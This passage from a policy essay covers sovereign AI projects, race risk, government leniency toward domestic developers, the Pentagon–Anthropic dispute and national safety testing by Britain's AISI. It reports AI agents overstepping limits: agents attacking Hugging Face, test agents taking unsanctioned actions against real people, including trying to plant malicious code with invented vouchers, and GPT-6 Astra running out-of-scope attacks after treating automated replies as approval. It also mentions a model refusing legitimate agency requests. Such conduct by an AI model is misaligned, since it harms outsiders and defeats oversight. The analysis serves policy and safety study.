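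| Two have a 2% risk each, but competition raises it to 3% each when there are six | 4% | 17% |

Developers share methods, so if a common training method teaches models to deceive their overseers, several companies might fail for the same reason. A follower that adapts a leader's open model could also inherit the flaw. Shared flaws make it less likely that at least one developer fails, but much more likely that all of them fail at once. A simultaneous failure of all six developers is almost impossible if they are independent, but happens about once a century in the shared-flaw case. A country hoping to fall back on its own model when foreign ones fail should therefore check whether its model was built the same way.

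Developers also differ in how careful they are. In the example, a careful developer and a careless one are together slightly more dangerous than six careful ones. A new national laboratory might be unusually cautious, or it might have fewer safety researchers and less practice at shutting systems down than OpenAI, whose own record in July 2026 was poor.

Finally, a newcomer can change how the others behave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing leaves less time and fewer resources for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse. Most of this pressure comes from the rivalry between the United States and China. A French or Indian laboratory would add to the pressure only if one of those two countries began to see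 it as a serious competitor.

### Could a newcomer be harmless, or even help?

Many sovereign projects will never catch up, so their defenders can reply that the leaders will ignore them. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states competing over risky technology, partly supports this. If the laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up, but the outcome is different when the rivals are highly hostile. The result in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is less reassuring, though an idealised experiment is weak evidence about how governments behave.

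More seriously, this reply overlooks that a developer can lose control of its AI without winning a race. Most of these models end when one developer wins and include only the winner's precautions, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation of their own model. OpenAI had not won a race when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If progress continues, a developer that is several months behind in 2028 will probably have more capable agents than those. So a follower may add to the risk of accidents even if it has no effect on the race. A laboratory that works only on modest local-language models neither affects the race nor adds to that risk.

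Another reply is that a public project would face less commercial pressure. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a government project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer path and encourage private competitors to slow down. The abstract of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper by three researchers, two of whom work at the school, calls this "cautious public entry" and says it can help in some environments.

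Gan is less optimistic that one laboratory's caution will make others cautious. In Gan's model, a little restraint by one laboratory makes its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each laboratory would be worth anyway. With three laboratories the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five, more than 15 times. If it is smaller, rivals speed up to take advantage. One laboratory's restraint always achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

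In the invented example, two developers each carry a 2% risk. Adding a third would keep the total at 4% only if the risk at each of the three were about 1.3%. A public laboratory that shared good safety research might achieve this. But governments rarely justify a national champion by promising to develop AI slowly, and ministers who have spent billions on one will put political pressure on it to produce results before an election, even if it faces no commercial pressure.

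Defenders can also argue that leaving advanced AI to one or two powers is dangerous in itself. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power supports this argument. A state that depends entirely on Washington or Beijing could do little if either abused its lead. A capable third developer would give other countries some protection, although it would spread power only among states, not within them.

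### Is "another party to the race" a bad reason?

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, criticises AI safety advocates for their reluctance to support European computing power and frontier models. He thinks there may be a sound economic case against such projects, but he rejects the objection that they "might create another party to the AI race". He thinks middle powers have almost no influence over what American and Chinese developers do. He argues that advocates who ask these countries to give up their own interests for a global cause will lose their audience and the chance to help those countries guard against misuse and economic decline.

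Leicht adds that neglecting middle powers could itself be dangerous. Countries important to the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough, and sudden shifts in power could set off wars. He suggests that stronger middle powers might one day become a third centre of influence over advanced AI.

He is right about much of this. Someone who opposes a data centre for Portuguese hospitals because it might speed up the race is probably wrong about that, and will be less persuasive when a real danger comes up. His political point also seems sound, since a government is unlikely to listen to a movement that always tells its country to want less.

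But although losing influence is a reason for advocates to be careful about raising the worry, it doesn't make the worry false. Leicht's position also contains a tension. If middle powers can't affect frontier development, a European frontier project will probably fail and the money could do more elsewhere. If they can become a third centre of gravity, they might well become another party to the race. So the more likely a project is to succeed, the stronger the race objection to it.

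### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would show whether leading developers react to followers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the American industry with models much closer to the frontier than many people expected. Investigators with access to internal schedules could check whether American developers shortened their safety tests or brought releases forward in response. If even DeepSeek had no such effect, a model from Canada or South Korea is unlikely to have one. If it did, the race argument would apply to strong followers as well as to developers trying to reach the frontier.

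Incident records would help evaluators assess the risk of accidents. Evaluators need to know how often each developer's systems act outside their limits, how long it takes someone to notice, and whether smaller developers do worse. Evaluators could also give the same tests to models from different countries. If a model that a national laboratory trained in its own way fails different tests than the American models do, it is a more useful backup for the country but also adds an independent source of failure to the world.

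A public project should also have to show that it is cautious. Its government could publish how much of the project's computing power goes to safety research, and name someone outside the project who can stop a training run. The clearest sign would be the project accepting a delay for safety reasons even though the delay hurt it. If its rivals then slowed down too, that would be good evidence for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result. If they used the delay to get further ahead, Gan's warning about one laboratory's restraint would seem more accurate.

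## Do governments oversee their own AI developers less strictly?

When a government imposes a costly safety delay on a public AI project, it has usually paid for the project itself. Ministers are in a similar position with a private national champion. They may have invested in the company, put its models into the army and the tax office, and promised voters that it would catch up with the Americans. These commitments give them reasons to spare the company expensive rules, keep its failures quiet and exempt its military work.

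Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, counts regulatory support among the things that make a company a national champion, so some leniency comes with that status. The US Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent outside AI. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion first.

A motive for leniency doesn't prove that governments are lenient, though. The record on AI is mixed, and one of the harshest actions a government has taken against a domestic AI company came after the company refused to loosen its limits.

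### Europe's fight over foundation models

In November 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, and negotiators disagreed about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper backing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) adds that breaking the codes would carry no penalties at first. The three governments wanted stricter rules for high-risk applications. These rules could cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model it runs on, as Fortune (2023) explained.

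Two of the three governments, France and Germany, had a company to protect. Chavez (2024) writes in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* that they supported funding rounds for Mistral and Aleph Alpha that same year. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been France's digital minister, handled the company's lobbying. These ties fit the conflict-of-interest explanation well but don't prove it. Italy signed the paper even though it had no developer of similar standing, and American companies also wanted light rules. The governments also argued that heavy regulation would hold back AI in general, and they may have sincerely believed this.

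They lost on the main point. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any that took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Providers that breach these duties can be fined. A code of practice helps companies show that they comply, but it doesn't replace the law. Mistral benefited from one exception, which frees open models below the top group from some of the paperwork. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, claimed that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the big American companies had "captured the policy-making process". It and two partner groups also said the final text largely exempted general-purpose AI, which is an overstatement given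 the duties above.

The pressure continued after the vote. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron courted investors by promising to "simplify" EU rules, as Frazier recounts, while French officials used the event to promote Mistral. In November 2025 the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, calls deregulation in practice. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). American companies benefit from the delay as much as European ones do, so the delay seems to reflect general anxiety about competitiveness more than a wish to favour Mistral.

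A country without its own AI champion may not be any stricter, because it still has to deal with other countries' champions. According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to its code for general-purpose models. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada was among the main targets, though it also has its own champion, Cohere. According to Chavez, the Canadian government led Cohere's 2024 funding round. Canada's proposed AI law, part of Bill C-27, died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament. The Centre partly blames a consultation dominated by industry, but it is hard to say how much of that influence was Canadian.

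### Military work

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exemption would probably exist even if Europe had no AI companies, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But it still affects oversight of a national champion with a defence business. A French developer that sells a general model to banks must comply with the Act, but if it builds a separate system that only the army uses, EU law requires no outside check, and the ministry that ordered the system may be the only body that inspects it.

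Frazier expects strong AI sovereignty to make such cases more common. In his account, security concerns push development towards institutions with clearances, and the cost of computing favours companies with close ties to defence ministries. Research that was once shared across borders then becomes secret. He supports this mainly with argument. However, Chavez found that very few governments building AI infrastructure publicly named defence or intelligence as a goal, though he suspects that both play a part.

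Secrecy is already an issue in the United States. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that recommends new military technologies. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the panel broke the law on open meetings and balanced membership. On 23 November the judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The non-profit running the project says that submitting ideas gives companies no advantage in contracts. The court has not yet decided whether the panel is legal, and nobody has shown that a supplier profited.

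### The Pentagon against Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

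On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", treating Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and take it without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

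Two days later Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused and gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law is out of date. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore allow much of what he feared.

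On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. The comparison below draws on the California order, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

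| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate one |
| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes, and the court found none | No; training Claude not to do certain tasks is enough |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
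| Result | Anthropic won; the judge also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The Pentagon won, by two votes to one |

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request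 was still pending in late November.

### Did Anthropic have a veto?

Anthropic had much less power over Claude than a veto would have given it. Its two limits were contract terms. It had no technical way to enforce them, and it couldn't see how the Pentagon was using the model. The government first claimed that Anthropic had a back door into models already installed on national-security systems, but dropped the claim in court.

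The appeals court was instead worried about Claude's design. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate" it, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). That fear doesn't depend on a back door, because a company that can't reach an installed model still trains the next one. Katsas also warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down during important military operations. There was one mild precedent in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

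The ruling could weaken human control of AI. The National Law Review points out that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can send out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. But developers also correct faulty models by updating or withdrawing them, and a company that wants to keep its Pentagon contracts might reasonably give up those abilities. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could use the law against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

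One argument for the Pentagon's side is that voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board. Other countries make the same argument against depending on American companies. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates if it keeps control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Common Dreams said, "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms". Amodei and the California judge both agreed that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and may choose other suppliers, so the legal fight was mostly about the penalties imposed in addition to the loss of the contract.

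Winning that fight gives the American state more control over its suppliers, but it doesn't put a person in charge of a weapon. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, while it needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract. A company's limits aren't secure either, because the company can trade them away, and Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its own. Congress could write both limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier and leave the decision with people voters can remove.

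The case is mixed evidence on whether a conflict of interest makes governments lenient toward their own AI developers. Washington was not lenient with Anthropic. But the Pentagon was acting as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, and it punished Anthropic for resisting more harshly than any safety regulator has punished an American AI company.

### Governments that did regulate

China is a better counterexample to the idea that governments go easy on the AI companies they support. Its government has put large sums into domestic AI and given favoured companies preferential access to computing power, according to Frazier. Since August 2023, it has also required companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, in addition to meeting the "core socialist" values requirement.

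However, much of that strictness concerns the content of chatbots' answers. A model whose answers always follow the Communist Party line can still be hard to stop when it runs as an agent. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a developer hasn't offered to the public, so they would not have covered an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

In the United States, the states have regulated AI more than the federal government has. Illinois passed a law on auditing AI developers in 2026, but the conflict of interest would hardly apply there because the state is not home to any of the leading developers and does not need their models to fight wars. California is a better test because it depends on the industry for tax revenue. In 2025 it required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, although its governor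 had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives notes that the White House, which treats AI as a contest with China, moved to block state AI rules. But the federal government also restricted Fable 5 within days of its release.

South Korea is in the middle. It is funding national models, and its general AI law took effect in January 2026, but it delayed fines for at least a year.

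### What only a home government can do

The best argument that sovereignty helps human control is that it gives a government legal reach, which Australia lacked after the Medicare breach. A foreign regulator's main power is to restrict access to its market, which gives it little leverage over a model that nobody sells there. If an unreleased model starts breaking into other companies' servers, the developer's home government can send police with a warrant and have a court order the company to stop that day.

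Rules about selling products may not apply while a developer is still using a model internally. A foreign regulator that enforces its rules also risks a quarrel with the developer's government, as the American letter to the Commission suggests.

How much a middle power gains depends on which danger it wants to control. If French hospitals switch from an American model to a French one, French inspectors can investigate the system used to treat French patients. That is an improvement, but it would not help against a foreign agent like the one in the Medicare portal. If France builds a frontier developer to extend its legal authority, the new authority will mainly cover risks that the developer itself creates.

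The value of legal authority over a developer also depends on how the government uses it. A government that cares about safety can demand tests from a domestic developer, but one that wants an unrestricted weapon can use the same authority to get rid of them. Hegseth could threaten to take Claude without its limits because Anthropic is an American company, and no European minister could have made the same threat.

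### Sovereign developers and their safety plans

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Mistral, Cohere, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42 signed alongside the leading American laboratories. Naver, G42 and Cohere published theirs by the February 2025 deadline. Mistral missed the deadline but later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework.

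The documents differ a good deal. Naver's covers loss of control as well as misuse and commits the company to an evaluation every three months, or sooner if a system's capability grows sixfold. G42's sets thresholds for biological and cyber threats, much like those of the American laboratories. Cohere's puts more weight on the everyday risks of business software. That may be reasonable while Cohere's models are well behind the frontier, but it would be a poor fit if they caught up.

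Independent ratings are of limited help here. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control superintelligence. That edition graded only American and Chinese companies, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison with Mistral, Cohere, Naver or G42. The Institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge, and its grades partly reflect how much a company discloses.

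### Too little money or too little will?

A developer's weak safety record could mean that it can't afford to do better, or that neither it nor its government cares enough about safety. The budgets make the first explanation plausible. Chavez puts Taiwan's TAIDE project at $7.4 million and the Swedish government's known contribution to its national model at about $560,000. The appeals court noted reports that valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion. A small team adapting one of Meta's models can't run a research programme on deception, and its model probably doesn't need one.

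Some precautions take little effort, though. In 2023, Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial version of a Chinese-language model. When asked about National Day, it gave 1 October, which is China's national day, not Taiwan's. Its developers blamed hallucinations and uses they hadn't expected, and Chavez suspects that training data from China made the problem worse. A Taiwanese schoolteacher testing the model for an afternoon would probably have caught the error.

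A government can also choose to have different safeguards. According to Chavez, SEA-LION's developers worried about a "West Coast American bias" in American models, which suggests they had some doubts about the guardrails as well as the data. A country may have good reasons to replace American rules about what a chatbot should say, but those reasons don't justify dropping tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions. A government that drops both can't attribute that decision to a limited budget.

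The conditions attached to public money are a useful sign of how much a government cares about safety. In the first round of South Korea's competition for a national model, which ended in January 2026, teams could earn up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. Safety could count within those categories but had no category of its own. The government eliminated Naver Cloud for relying on foreign technology, because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. It could also have disqualified teams for failing a safety test, with little extra effort.

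## Why does independent national evaluation serve both goals?

When a government's own experts run the safety tests that can disqualify a model, both national control of AI and human control over AI benefit. The state no longer has to take the word of a foreign company that is trying to sell it the model, and the people overseeing the system get a better view of what it does, which they need before they can correct or stop it.

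Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, compared the problem to aviation in a February 2026 discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Singapore doesn't own Boeing or Airbus, she said, but it can't run a busy airport without caring how manufacturers build planes and engineers maintain them. A country that buys its AI models abroad is in much the same position.

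Testing is also much less likely than a national frontier laboratory to speed up a race, because it gives rival developers little reason to hurry. An institute can find faults in a model far more capable than anything its own country could build. Testing still carries risks, since testers often run powerful models with the safeguards off, and a British test of this kind went wrong in July 2026.

### What a tester needs

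Anyone with an ordinary customer account can find out whether a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but finding out what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards takes much more. A state can supply only part of what is needed.

| Requirement | What a state can supply alone | What depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | A law that requires it, for models sold in its market | The date, the version and the time allowed |
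| A version without safeguards | An altered copy of an open model | Any such version of a closed model |
| Computing power | Machines for open models and simulated networks | Capacity to run a closed model |
| Secure premises | Isolated networks, guards and monitoring | Whether it trusts them with an unreleased model |
| Expert staff | Salaries and security clearances | Explanations of how it trained the model |
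| Legal authority | Powers over companies in its territory or market | Cooperation beyond the reach of those powers |
| Freedom to publish | Its own decision, for open models | Any secrecy terms attached to access |

Early access matters because evaluators who test a model after release can warn users but can't delay the release. Removing the safeguards also matters, since a test with them on may measure little else.

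The computing power needed to evaluate a model is easy to underestimate. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on a single simulated attack. The best model's performance was still improving as it neared that limit. An institute with a much lower limit would probably have reported that the model was weaker and less worrying.

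Staff may be the hardest resource for a government to secure, because the same people can work for the developers. CFG's *AI Preparedness*, a set of proposals for Europe from a Brussels think tank, recommends paying government experts close to what industry pays. As AISI argued in 2024, state testers can also use national-security information when they judge a risk. Private testers usually lack that information.

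A state needs almost nothing from the developer to test an open model, but nobody can recall such a model once it is released. The state has less freedom to test closed models, which usually lead the field.

### Britain's institute

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, calls AISI the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

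AISI's access to closed models rests on agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with both bodies as voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have promised to work with AISI as part of wider memoranda with the British government, and Google DeepMind has a research partnership with it. These agreements give AISI access that no British law requires, including the ability to switch off some developers' filters. But a developer can decide not to share its next model, and AISI reportedly did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

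AISI also has financial ties to AI developers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £27 million that AISI leads, according to DSIT's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In October 2026 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. OpenAI's gift supports outside researchers and is small compared with AISI's budget. The credits are more troubling, because a government that builds its defences around donated models may become reluctant to challenge the donors. So far, however, AISI has published some very unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic.

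### Testing Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the company declined to release it publicly because of the model's hacking ability. This could have been a responsible decision, good advertising or both. AISI was well placed to check this ability because it had run comparable tests on other models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

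AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model looks for a hidden piece of data in a vulnerable system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. In the second, a model tries to take over a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the chain in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

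Mythos Preview failed another simulation, Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. The networks also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and that its ability against well-defended ones was unknown. That finding is more useful to a government deciding which of its systems to repair first than a developer's statement that its model is too dangerous to sell.

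In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The rise from 3 to 6 on the company network is weaker evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time.

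AISI has also had to keep revising its estimate of how fast models' cyber capabilities are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the new trend as well, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

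### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing an old simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber filters off. It also left the internet on so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions:

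| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they were not 17 separate decisions to misbehave. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were alert.

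The episode began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th. They stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, faster than OpenAI stopped its own agents that month. Nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran, so it was general security monitoring that caught the problem. Some prompts contained mistakes that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI accepts that this may have contributed.

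AISI, which is meant to help people control AI, briefly lost control of some AI itself. This suggests that each extra tester adds risk as well as benefit, because it is another place where powerful models run without their usual filters. The risk doesn't cancel the benefit, though. AISI disclosed the incident, asked METR to work on an independent review, and began tightening its network controls. It also learned something unexpected about Mythos 5, although this was a poor way to learn it because strangers bore the risk.

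### Astra and the two rankings

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it called its best-aligned model, on 3 September 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they exceeded their permitted scope. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none, when both were tested without the safeguards used in its products.

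Before Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack software outside the scope of its assignment. The test ran in a simulation that touched no real systems, with the cyber filters off. GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete attack of this kind and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, but Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

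Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company that relied on such requests as a safeguard would need a person to answer them.

Both results can be true, because the tests were different. OpenAI may have fixed the kind of failure it already knew about while a related kind remained or grew worse. OpenAI's account doesn't establish this, and the published percentages alone don't show how much chance affected either result. Still, this is the best example of why a second tester is useful. A ministry that had read only the launch page would have expected Astra to stay within its limits better than the older model, but Astra did worse on AISI's task.

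AISI's approach has a milder form of the same weakness. AISI says that past incidents are valuable material for new tests, but that finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown remains an open problem.

By December AISI had a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Internet access was off this time, but AISI made another setup error, which gave the models more access at the start than it intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and unlike most modern ones, and that no human defenders were watching it.

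AISI had expected the test to stay useful much longer. A national institute can't buy a set of tests once and keep using it, because a test can't distinguish between new models if they all pass it.

### Who gets to test?

As of May 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to have received Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Indian Express' reprint of a *New York Times* report. The EU's AI Office and the institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore had not received it. Some may never have asked, so Anthropic did not necessarily refuse them all. Anthropic's later models reached other governments unevenly, as Australia and the EU's cybersecurity agency found.

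Unlike Britain, the EU relies on law. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

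On paper, these powers are much stronger than anything AISI has. But they apply to models on the European market, and the most worrying model may be one its developer has not put on sale anywhere. The Act also doesn't specify whether a developer must hand over a version with its safeguards removed. AISI gets such versions because companies trust it, and a regulator that can fine them may get only what the law requires. It should be harder for a company to withdraw Europe's access, but Britain has so far had earlier and deeper access.

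Smaller institutes have neither advantage to the same degree. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University and specialises in testing methods and Asian languages. Both can do good work on open models and on products already for sale, but neither is backed by a law like the EU's or, as far as is publicly known, has early access to as wide a range of American models as Britain's does.

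These bodies cooperate through an international network, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1. The second exercise tested two models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages. In July 2025 AISI described a third, on agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss best practice.

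The first two exercises used models with downloadable weights, so no institute had to ask for special access. They mainly tested whether different laboratories get the same results from the same test. That work is necessary, but it didn't give Canadian or Japanese testers early access to a closed frontier model. Britain and the United States did test closed models together in 2024 before their release, including OpenAI's o1, under an arrangement between the two countries.

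### What happens after a bad result?

AISI neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains. It tells the developer what it found and hopes the developer will fix it. There is some evidence that this works. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation of the model. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and the developers might have made some of those improvements without AISI's help.

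The American centre has had similar success with far less money, which suggests that a small team with good access can find important flaws. In July 2025 its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI initially shared information that helped them understand the product, and their demonstration attack worked about half the time.

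But if a developer releases the model anyway, the public may learn about a problem late. AISI published its Astra findings 25 days after the release began. The Zero Energy results came out about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the one on sale had stricter safeguards. This is a fair point about the risk to ordinary customers, but it is less reassuring about what happens if the safeguards fail or the company uses the model internally.

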